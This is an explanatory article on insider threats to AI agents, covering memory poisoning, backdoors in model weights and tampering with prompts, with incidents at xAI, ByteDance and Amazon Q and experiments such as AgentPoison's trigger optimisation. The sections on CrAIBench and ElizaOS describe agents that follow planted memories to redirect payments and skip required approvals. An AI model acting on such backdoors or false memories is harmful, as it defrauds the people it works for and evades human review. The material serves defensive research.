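# Insider threats to AI agents: memory tampering, model backdoors and configuration abuse

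## The parts of an AI agent and what an insider can do to them

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a neural network that produces text, chooses each next step and ordinary programs carry it out. Organisations use agents to write software, browse the web and process paperwork, and many agents keep records between sessions to draw on earlier work. An insider threat to an agent comes from someone who misuses standing access to its internals. That person may rewrite the agent's stored records, plant a hidden behaviour in its model, or alter the trusted prompts and settings it loads.

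### How an agent pays an invoice

A manufacturer might use an accounts-payable agent that reads suppliers' invoices, stores their bank details and sends the payments. A paper mill emails an invoice, and a clerk asks the agent to pay the month's bills.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, loads the configuration. For this agent that means a prompt with the company's payment rules, descriptions of the tools that the model may call, and a sum above which a person must approve the transfer.
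2. The harness searches the memory store, a database of entries from earlier sessions, for whatever bears on the mill, and copies the closest matches into the prompt. Engineers call this step retrieval. One of the entries gives the mill's account number.
3. The model processes the whole prompt and produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. It might look up the purchase order first and then request a transfer.
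4. The harness compares the call with its approval rules, runs the tool with the company's banking credentials and adds the result to the prompt. Model and harness go back and forth in this way until the job is done.
5. The agent may write a new entry to the memory store, for example that the mill's March invoice went to a certain account. A later session can retrieve that entry as a fact.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into much the same parts. In its account, the model is both a planner that breaks the task into steps and an actor that carries them out, and larger systems use a separate model for each role.

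How much harm a corrupted part can do depends heavily on the harness, which prepares the model's context, manages memory, executes tool calls, supplies credentials and applies approvals (Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). If the payment agent can only draft transfers for a clerk to release, the clerk may notice a wrong account number before any money is sent. But if the harness holds live banking credentials and the approval limit is high, the agent can send the money to the wrong account without anyone reviewing the transfer.

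The parts also accept much of what they receive from one another without checking it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how the model relies on the system prompt, the memory layer on whatever retrieval returns, and the tool layer on the results of function calls. The mill's account number reaches the model as one line of text among many. Unless the harness adds a label, nothing in that line shows whether a clerk typed it, the agent inferred it from an email, or a database administrator changed it last night.

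### Who counts as an insider

In their survey, Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have when the attack runs, regardless of what they needed to prepare it. An external adversary cannot interact with the agent directly and can only alter material the agent may read, such as a web page or an invoice. A user-level adversary can put text into the agent's input. An internal adversary can access some or all of the agent's internal components, and Kim and colleagues put model poisoning and memory poisoning in this category. They consider internal access the strongest assumption and the most severe threat, but also "less practical".

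That last judgement makes sense for a stranger, who has to break in first, but it is much less convincing for an administrator who maintains the memory database. The scheme also places poisoned tool descriptions under the external adversary, with third-party tools in mind, so an employee who edits a tool description has no obvious place in it. Sorting by access at the time of the attack works badly for dormant attacks, because a contractor can plant a false entry in the memory store and leave the job months before the agent acts on it.

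The definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, fits the departed contractor better because it covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and the people who develop the organisation's products. It covers carelessness and accidents as well as malice. For the payment agent, the relevant people are the engineer who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the company's own examples), the developer who maintains the prompts, the administrators at the hosting company, and anyone who has stolen one of their accounts, since a login looks the same whoever uses it.

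Whether someone is an insider depends on their access to the agent, not on who employs them. Kim and colleagues would class an accounts clerk who can only type requests as a user-level adversary, while a hosting administrator who has never met anyone at the manufacturer may be an internal one. Chu also distinguishes between developers and operators, who are both near the top of the trust order. A dishonest developer can poison the training or write a harmful system prompt. A dishonest operator, who runs the agent, controls which tools and outside packages it connects to and what the logs record. An operator who can tamper with an agent may therefore also be able to stop the logs from recording the tampering.

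CISA updated its guide for insider-threat programmes in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, which is a different problem from a person tampering with an agent. Writers on AI safety also use "insider threat" to mean an agent that misbehaves inside the organisation running it, which is a separate subject.

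### Knowing, changing and vouching

Security researchers often call a strong attacker "white-box", and it is tempting to read the term as "able to do whatever an insider can". Insiders differ a great deal, though, in which powers they hold. White-box access is full knowledge of an agent's internals: its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), prompts, memory design and defences. Write access is the power to change one of those parts. Signing authority is the power to vouch for a file or record, by holding a signing key or approving a release. At the manufacturer, the three might fall out like this:

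| Person | Knows | Can change | Can vouch for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer who left last month | The whole design, as of last month | Nothing | Nothing |
| Database administrator | The memory entries and their format | The memory store | Nothing |
| Engineer who fine-tunes the model | The weights and the training data | The weights, before release | Nothing, if a colleague approves releases |
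| Head of supplier records | Little about the agent | Bank details, through the official form | Bank details |
| Administrator of the agent's server | Everything on the machine | Everything on the machine | Whatever the keys on the machine can sign |

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates an attacker's capabilities from their knowledge. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models such as classifiers, including control over training data, model parameters and source code. Knowledge is graded on its own scale. White-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, are studied to test it against the worst case. NIST notes that reading the parameters or code can make an attack stronger, even if the attacker cannot modify them.

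Some papers on agents follow this usage closely. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studies an email assistant whose attacker has white-box knowledge of the system prompt, the memory backend and the tools. The attacker cannot alter the code or the prompt, cannot read or write the memory store, and does not have the model's weights, so every attack must arrive through the emails that the assistant reads. The paper justifies assuming this knowledge on the grounds that an attacker can replicate a public deployment and probe the copy. It leaves direct poisoning of the memory out of scope as less realistic. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) likewise gives its white-box attacker complete knowledge of the defence but no keys and no way to write raw entries.

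Neither of these attackers could edit the database directly. A low success rate against them is good evidence that a defence still works after its design leaks, but it doesn't show whether the defence would stop a database administrator, who can edit the database directly.

Other papers use "white-box" more broadly, to cover changing a model as well as reading it. The adversary in *BadEngram* (2026) obtains white-box access to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, then modifies some of the parameters and distributes the result. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines the white-box attacker by access to weights, architecture and training information, connects that attacker with insider threats, and lists backdoors in the weights among the resulting attacks. It doesn't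 comment on the difference between reading the weights and changing them, which a backdoor requires. Its grey-box category should describe partial knowledge, but it includes compromised insiders "with only limited authority", which describes what they may do rather than what they know. Chu treats an attacker's position and knowledge as separate dimensions but then explains white-box as "full access", which again leaves unclear whether the attacker can change the model or only read it.

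Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change their own copy. Getting the manufacturer to run the altered copy requires something more, such as write access to the server, a signature that the server accepts, or a purchasing department that downloads models from unknown sources.

### A hidden rule and the places it can sit

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Matsuoka gives a definition broad enough to cover the whole agent, in the form of a conditional policy. If $s$ stands for the circumstances in which the agent acts, made up of the four parts $(x, e, m, h)$, the policy is:

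$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1, \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in given circumstances. On the right-hand side, the system follows a malicious pattern of behaviour when the trigger is present and the normal one otherwise.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the payment agent |
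| --- | --- | --- |
| $\theta$ | The model's parameters | The weights of the company's fine-tuned model |
| $x$ | Current conversational input | The clerk's request to pay the month's bills |
| $e$ | State of the environment, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions | The mill's invoice |
| $m$ | Persistent memory or configuration | The entry with the mill's account number |
| $h$ | State and policy of the harness | The approval limit and the banking credentials |
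| $a$ | An output or external action | A bank transfer |
| $T$ | The trigger predicate, a test that gives 1 or 0 | Whether the invoice comes from the mill and exceeds €50,000 |

Suppose the malicious behaviour is sending the money to a different account. The attacker wants this to succeed when $T = 1$ and the agent to perform normally when $T = 0$, with few accidental activations. If the agent misdirected every payment, suppliers would complain within weeks.

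An insider can put this rule in several places, including the model itself. The engineer can fine-tune the model on examples in which large invoices from the mill go to the second account. No file then contains the rule in words, but every copy of the model file includes its effect. Emptying the memory store doesn't remove it.

The database administrator can get the same result by adding a false memory entry that lists another bank for the mill's large invoices. The model has not been tampered with, but it treats the entry as true. The repair is to rebuild the memory store from reliable records, since a replacement model would read the same false entry.

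The developer can write the rule into the system prompt or the description of the transfer tool. The rule then survives restarts and reaches every agent that takes its configuration from the same update. Matsuoka also points to the templates that come packaged with a model and turn a conversation into the exact text the model processes. Editing a template can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so a check of the weights alone would not detect the edit.

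The transfer can look the same in the logs whichever person did it, but investigators need different evidence to trace each version. Matsuoka therefore reserves the term "weight backdoor" for a rule that sits mainly in $\theta$ and calls the others contextual or harness-level.

Only the label in the formula marks the malicious branch as malicious. A real paper mill may well want large payments sent to another bank, and the company would then properly record a rule with the same structure. The difference is whether someone entitled to make the decision made it. A defender may be unable to tell this from the content of the entry alone, and needs to know who wrote it and on what basis.

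Testing is also hard, because the trigger can depend on any of the four parts of $s$, including the date, the organisation's language or location, the presence of a particular tool, or state that builds up over several turns. A tester who puts thousands of questions to the model in a chat window varies little besides $x$. Matsuoka concludes that such a test cannot certify how the same model behaves inside a different harness.

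Two more terms from that analysis help distinguish backdoors from ordinary trickery. An implant is latent if it changes how the system will act in future but stays inactive under ordinary conditions, and durable if clearing the current context does not remove it. A hostile instruction in an invoice is neither if it takes effect at once and disappears when the session ends. It becomes durable if the agent copies it into memory.

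One person can also plant the rule for another to trigger. The administrator adds the entry in spring, and an accomplice at the mill, who needs no access to the agent, sends a large invoice in autumn. Neither act alone looks much like an attack. CISA classes partnerships between insiders and outsiders as collusive threats.

### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public formula computes from a file or record. If someone changes one digit of the mill's account number, the formula gives a different value, so comparing it with the stored hash exposes the edit. A database administrator who can also overwrite the stored hash can hide the edit by replacing that hash with a new one.

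A digital signature protects against that administrator by using two keys. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to disown later. If the head of supplier records signs the mill's entry, the database administrator can no longer alter the account number unnoticed, but the head of supplier records can still sign an entry with a false number.

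Provenance is a record of where an entry came from and who wrote it. The record for the mill's account number might list the head of supplier records as the writer and a letter from the mill as the source. Ouyang and Hou attach the writer, the time and a hash of the source data to every memory entry and cover them all with one signature, so that nobody without the key can substitute another author without detection. The host process, which is the program that runs the agent, holds the keys. This is safe enough against the database administrator, but a server administrator who can reach the keys can sign anything.

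Lineage is the part of provenance that records which earlier entries a new entry derives from. Suppose the agent reads an email claiming that the mill has changed banks, stores a summary of it, and weeks later uses the summary to write an entry headed "current supplier details". The agent's signature on that entry is genuine because the agent did write it, and only the lineage shows that the information came from the email.

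Attestation extends the checking from records to machines. The IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a scheme for this in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and another party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. One of the document's examples is a bank system that may refuse to transact with a system of unknown state. The manufacturer's bank could similarly demand signed hashes of the model file and prompt loaded on the agent's server, and reject any transfer if they differ from the hashes of the approved versions. This check depends on a trusted base, the components that a defence assumes to be uncorrupted, which here includes the list of approved versions. If an insider adds an altered prompt to that list, a server that has loaded it will pass the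 check.

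## Recorded incidents and surveys of the research

Few cases of insider tampering have become public, and most of the details come from the companies concerned. The best-known case involved a prompt. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One of those questions was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

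### A changed prompt at xAI

xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got round it, as xAI admitted in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, revise the review process and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock, Space Daily reported. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that xAI was introducing safeguards so that employees could not update Grok without a review. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff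 involved.

The safeguard for employees suggests that the person had write access to the prompt as part of the job and lacked only the authority to approve the change. Review gives little protection if the server will load an unreviewed prompt. If only the reviewers held the signing key, a signature check at loading time would have stopped this insider, but it would not stop a dishonest reviewer. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, as long as the server runs the published version.

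xAI had blamed an unauthorised modification for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are right, someone got an unapproved prompt into service twice within a few months, and whatever xAI changed after the first time did not make review compulsory.

The May change had effectively no trigger, so Grok raised the subject with almost anyone and users noticed within hours. If the same person had written an instruction that applied only to questions about one company, it could have stayed in place much longer.

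### Interference with model training at ByteDance

In November 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was suing a former intern for tampering with the code of a project to train an AI model. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern, a doctoral student, interfered with the project in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but that a suit against an intern for such a large sum is unusual.

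ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged its large language model, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, the company denied losses running to millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors. It said the interference affected a research initiative in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects. Its $1.1 million claim against him is a little hard to reconcile with that account.

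The intern was a capable researcher. That December, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave an award to an image-generation paper he co-wrote, which a ByteDance department published with Peking University (Shenzhen Daily, *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award*, 2024).

These are ByteDance's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, an intern motivated by a workplace grievance had enough write access to disrupt training for weeks. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. ByteDance's complaint describes sabotage and is not evidence of a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider interference with training infrastructure quite plausible but leave it out of their analysis, so the most detailed study of who might attack AI models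 does not cover the clearest public allegation against an employee.

### An outsider with an insider's credentials

Many programmers use Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, through an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 a stranger put malicious code into an official release of that extension.

The intruder got in through the service that builds the software. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a build service may compile and test the proposal automatically. The build service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, held an access token, which works much like a password, for the repository containing the extension's code. The token carried more permissions than it should have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder extracted it from the memory of the build environment,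 according to a companion AWS bulletin (2025). This gave the intruder write access to the repository, like a member of the team.

Johnivan (2025) reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that the malicious code entered the repository on 13 July and was released to the public in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. It contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe data. The release process included whatever was in the repository, so nobody at AWS had to approve the code separately. A syntax error kept the code from running on users' machines, and AWS says that no customer's environment changed. Johnivan describes the intruder's aim as a warning about the product's security, and reports speculation that working code might have put a million developers at risk.

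AWS discovered the intrusion while investigating a flaw in the build service that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped it address. It replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and issued a new version. AWS published its first bulletin on 23 July, six days after releasing version 1.84.0. It also advised customers not to automatically build proposed code changes from untrusted contributors, and to revoke write permissions that a build does not need.

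A signature on the release would not have helped, because the altered extension was a genuine AWS release and the signature would have covered the malicious code too. Customers can use the hash of version 1.84.0 in the bulletin to identify the bad file, but only now that AWS has disclosed the problem.

AWS had a similar near miss soon afterwards. In August 2025 the security company Wiz found that filters on several AWS repositories, meant to let only trusted accounts start certain builds, could let other accounts through. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could have used the gap to obtain the token of an automation account with full administrative rights over one repository. That account could both push code and approve other people's changes, so a single stolen token would have given the attacker write access and signing authority, and a rule that one person writes and another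 approves would have given no protection. AWS blamed the settings of individual projects and said that the build service itself was sound. It fixed the problem within 48 hours and detected no abuse, according to TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability*. The account belonged to a general software library, not an AI agent, but agents depend on libraries and build systems like these.

### Access without an insider

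The recent incidents Kim and colleagues list include servers that exposed users' chats and credentials. Anyone who finds such a server doesn't need to steal a credential to read what only the operator's staff should see. This gives them some of an insider's knowledge. Whether they also get write access depends on how the server is set up and on what the exposed credentials unlock.

Attackers can also tamper with a model through its training data. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. This is the only case here in which hidden behaviour ended up in a model's weights, and the researcher had no internal access.

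Someone who poisons public data in this way cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. An employee who can see the filters is more likely to succeed. The case shows that planted training data can reach a released model, but not how often insiders try to plant it.

### Why the record is thin

These cases became public for reasons that would not apply to a careful insider. Anyone who asked Grok a question could see the problem. The Amazon intruder, on Johnivan's account, wanted to make a point. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August and addressed the matter publicly in October, after rumours had spread. If a company found a false entry in its agent's memory, corrected it and quietly dismissed an administrator, there would be no public record. A backdoor whose trigger had not yet occurred would also leave none.

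This makes under-reporting likely but doesn't show how much of it there is. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share intelligence about threats. The centre might learn of cases that companies would never announce. For now, the absence of a public example is weak evidence that something does not happen. The same caution applies to Matsuoka, who found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant implant led through every stage to destruction across many agents.

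### What researchers study

Because so few incidents have been recorded, a reader might look to the research literature to judge which attacks matter. The largest available review, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), covers 274 papers on the use of agents in security, threats to agents and defences. Eighty-six of the papers concern threats, and 77 of those state what access the attacker has to the model. The numbers of papers given below are calculated from the review's percentages.

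| What the attacker has | Share | Papers | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to the model only (black-box) | 51.9% | 40 | 77 |
| No access to the model | 27.3% | 21 | 77 |
| The model's weights or gradients (white-box) | 15.6% | 12 | 77 |
| Partial knowledge, such as the system prompt (grey-box) | 5.2% | 4 | 77 |
| Training or gradient access | 20.9% | 18 | 86 |
| Power to execute tools | 5.8% | 5 | 86 |
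| A channel for messages between agents | 3.5% | 3 | 86 |
| Write access to memory | 2.3% | 2 | 86 |

The percentages in the two halves of the table have different bases. Shahriar and colleagues do not state the base for the lower four rows, but those percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 86 and not out of 77. If the base is 86, only two papers give the attacker the power that a database administrator routinely has.

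Shahriar and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers who have the model's weights or gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights), so the 15.6% is not the share of papers about insiders. Under their definitions, the attacker whom Das and colleagues call white-box would be grey-box because that attacker does not have the weights. A database administrator who could overwrite the agent's memory but only send queries to its model would count as black-box.

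More papers require training or gradient access than give the attacker white-box access. Some of the gap may come from the nine papers that do not state the attacker's access. The gap may also exist because people can poison a model's training data without seeing its weights, as Pliny did.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that convenience explains part of the pattern, since a black-box experiment needs neither model weights nor training equipment. Researchers also tend to assume the attacker has whatever access the chosen attack requires. Those who study backdoors assume access to training because that is when the trigger is inserted. But several teams studying memory tampering did not need to assume write access, because they found ways to plant false records through ordinary conversation with the agent.

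Other reviews show a similar focus on outsiders. Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records from six databases and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Thirty-six of these deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads, and three deal with memory poisoning. A separate table lists 41 for memory poisoning, but it counts occurrences across system components, so one paper can be counted many times. Hossain and colleagues also attribute the imbalance to convenience, since a researcher can test many prompt attacks in a single exchange with a commercial model. They scored the papers' quality on four criteria from 0 to 5, and real-world applicability had the lowest mean, at 2.9.

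Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025, which include 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. Because their survey is about agents, they reasonably left out work on models that are not part of one. Much research on backdoors concerns a model on its own, however, so their collection will understate how much is known about model backdoors. The three reviews overlap in period and subject, so adding their counts would count some papers more than once.

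These counts show where defenders have little evidence to draw on, but they do not measure how often attacks occur. Readers cannot infer from two papers on write access to memory how many database administrators are dishonest, or whether any are. Of the 25 benchmark papers in Shahriar and colleagues' collection, 14 test what happens when tools return hostile text and one tests persistent memory. Many benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, so they cannot test whether a record planted in one session is used in the next. Teams that study memory have therefore had to build their own tests.

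Reported results are also hard to compare because researchers use "attack success rate" to mean how often a false record enters the agent's memory store, how often the agent retrieves it, or how often the agent acts on it. For one attack on agents' memory, Shahriar and colleagues quote 81.2% at retrieval and 62.6% for the attack from start to finish. In another case, the rate at the earlier stage was about five times the final rate. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which event it counts and out of how many trials.

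### Is direct access realistic?

Several teams that study memory poisoning deliberately exclude direct tampering. Das and colleagues consider it less realistic than an attack by email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call earlier studies impractical because the attacker either has direct access to the memory store or can use the agent itself, which would require the user's credentials. They assume that user accounts are secure and that cryptographic or logical isolation fully protects the memory against tampering from outside the agent.

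Torres and colleagues include what they call internal adversaries, such as employees, contractors and vendors. These people know who works with whom and on which projects, so they can write more convincing messages than a stranger. But they can only send messages, so tests against them also don't cover attacks by a database administrator.

Sceptics reasonably point out that most attacks in the literature succeed without special privileges. An attacker who can get a false record stored by sending an email has no reason to break into a database, so it is sensible to defend against the easier attack first. It also seems odd to worry about an administrator planting false memories if that administrator could do the same damage directly, for instance by logging in to the bank and sending the money.

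The second point depends on who holds which powers, because direct tampering is most useful to an insider when the agent can do things that the insider can't. An administrator with the banking credentials has little reason to tamper with the agent's memory. The manufacturer's database administrator has no such credentials and could not pay anyone without the agent. But by entering a false account number in the memory store, they could make the agent send money to that account under its own name.

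The objection about credentials is even weaker, because an administrator at a company that hosts the memory database needs no user's password, and neither do the operator's own backend staff. If many users share one store, a single edit can affect all of them. Outsiders also steal credentials, as the Amazon case showed. Most of the memory studies examine attacks by a stranger with an email account. Researchers can reasonably assume that the store is safe from tampering in order to isolate one problem for study, but a defence against insiders would have to provide that safety.

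### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne have made the fullest attempt to rank the people who might tamper with an AI model. They focus on the most advanced general-purpose models and the companies that develop them. They rank nation-states as the most likely attackers because of their motives, resources and record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial facilities. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as "moderately likely" attackers, though terrorist organisations have less chance of success. The fourth group is AI systems that have acquired goals of their own.

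Insider and nation-state threats overlap, because an intelligence service can recruit employees or steal their accounts. The report opens with an imagined attack in which Chinese operatives use credentials stolen from engineers to study an AI company's data filters, then flood public code repositories with text that will pass them. In one variant, people already placed inside the target organisations activate the resulting backdoor by adding its trigger phrase to files there.

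Insiders matter most in post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's behaviour on smaller, mostly private datasets. Poisoning these datasets usually requires internal access. An insider can examine the filters and write examples that will get through, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the internet. They note that some developers also train on users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate.

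Banerjee and Aarne also weigh the legal risk to insiders. An insider who works for a foreign government may face prosecution under American espionage law. The risk to other insiders is less clear. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an authorised employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

All these ratings are judgements. Banerjee and Aarne do not count attempts by any group, and their one example of a real attack on a model came from an outsider. They do give their reasons, but one of them does not carry over to agents. They leave financially motivated criminals off the list because corrupting a model is difficult and earns little compared with ransomware or theft. That may be right for a general-purpose model at a large developer, but it is much less convincing for an agent that pays invoices, where one false record could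 redirect a large transfer and the insider needs no skill in machine learning. Researchers seem to take the financial motive seriously. Of the 79 threat papers in Shahriar and colleagues' collection that state an objective, 35.4% include financial harm.

Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's, but requiring a colleague's approval for each change can restrain them. Executives are harder to restrain because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. If such an executive can order the release of an altered model, the company will sign it, and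 customers who check the signature will find it valid.

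## Experiments that alter an agent's stored memory

None of the public cases involved an administrator who planted false entries in an agent's memory. The evidence on what such entries can do comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker and count how often the agent does what the attacker wants. Depending on the experiment, the attacker can alter the memory store, the conversation history, the plan for a task in progress, or the numbers a model holds while it generates an answer.

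### A few records among thousands

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) developed AgentPoison, an early attack of this kind. The attacker can add a few records to the agent's memory store and knows the retriever, the component that searches the store, but does not change the model's weights. The paper's settings include a memory store hosted by an outside company, so an administrator at that company could be the attacker.

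The retriever uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. These numbers give the text's position in a space of many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a request comes in, the retriever computes its position and returns the nearest records. It would normally return a planted record only when someone asks about that record's subject, and it would return genuine records alongside it.

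An attacker who has the embedding model can work out in advance where any text will land. AgentPoison uses this to search for a short phrase that moves every request containing it into a part of the space with no genuine records. The planted records contain the same phrase, so they are the nearest neighbours of any such request. That phrase is the trigger, written $\tau$ here, and the search for it solves this problem:

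$$\min_{\tau}\; L_{\text{uni}}(\tau) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(\tau) \le \eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(\tau) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

$$L_{\text{uni}}(\tau) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus \tau) - c_n\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus \tau) - \bar{E}(\tau)\rVert$$

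$Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, $E(q \oplus \tau)$ is the position of a request with the phrase added, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that genuine records form. $\bar{E}(\tau)$ is the average position of the requests with the phrase. The first term falls as those requests move away from the genuine records, and the second falls as they bunch together. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The two constraints require that the phrase lead the model to the attacker's chosen action and that it read naturally.

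Chen and colleagues tried the attack on three research agents, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3.

| Agent | Records in memory | Planted | Test cases | Attacker's aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | About 23,000 | 20 | 250 | A sudden stop |
| Question answering | About 10,000 | 4 | 229 | A wrong or useless answer |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 | 100 | Deletion of patient data |

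On average, the retriever returned only planted records in 81.2% of triggered cases. When it did, the model chose the target action 59.4% of the time. The intended final effect, such as a dangerous change of course, occurred in 62.6% of cases. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval stage. It also gives the planted share as below 0.1% of the records, but two records in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

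Even the 62.6% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. With Llama 3, the question-answering agent took the target action in about 22% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, but gave a wrong or useless final answer in about 72% of all cases. Without an attack, it answered only about half the questions correctly.

A developer who has left the company may not know which embedding model the agent uses now, so an attack may depend on whether a trigger made for one model works on another. Chen and colleagues tested this by making triggers for one of five embedding models and trying them on the others, and on an OpenAI model that they could query but not inspect. They report that triggers generally transferred well, especially between models trained in similar ways, though they show this in charts and give no overall rate. Their explanation is that a region that is unusual for one embedding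 model tends to be unusual for others trained on similar text. If so, replacing the embedding model when a developer leaves is weak protection.

The trigger also has to appear in the request. A clerk at the manufacturer would have no reason to type an odd phrase, but if the harness searches memory using the text of the invoice, an accomplice at the paper mill could include the phrase in the invoice.

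### Rewriting the history or the plan

A planted entry needs no special trigger if the agent reads it every time. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, keeps its whole conversation history in an external database, across users and applications, and feeds it back to the model. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what such an agent works from at time $t$ as a context with four parts:

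$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

In the tuple $(p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$, $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is outside data such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. Someone with write access to the database can add false material $\delta_h$ to the history and leave the rest unchanged, which gives $(p_t, d_t, k, h_t \oplus \delta_h)$. Insiders are among the people expected to have that access.

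Researchers tested memory tampering on an ElizaOS agent that helps users transfer tokens. They inserted an entry about redirecting transfers into its stored memory. A user then asked for a payment to a named recipient on a test network, where tokens have no value, and the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address instead. This single demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Their paper also reports a transfer of real funds, but that instruction arrived in a public reply on X and involved no memory tampering.

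ElizaOS keeps wallet keys in separate plugins, where the model cannot access them. That protects the keys from theft, but the model still decides when to call a plugin and whom to pay. A harness that compared the recipient in the tool call with the one in the user's request would have stopped this transfer. That check would not help the manufacturer, because its clerk asks the agent to pay the month's bills without specifying the account numbers.

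Patlan and colleagues measured success rates with CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks they built. They ran 135 multi-step tasks with 564 planted instructions on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark inserts the false memory directly into the prompt and presents it as retrieved from earlier sessions. It uses no database or retriever, so it measures how often a model follows a false memory that has already reached it. The more capable models followed false memories less often, but the strongest still did what the attacker wanted 55.1% of the time. Similar instructions placed in tool-call results almost never worked on that model.

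One version of the system prompt required agents to ask the user before any financial transaction. Agents often went ahead without asking in the environment with the most manipulative memories, some of which included claims that the action already had approval. Other text the model reads can override a rule that exists only in the prompt. An approval step in the harness's code avoids this weakness, provided the insider can't edit the harness.

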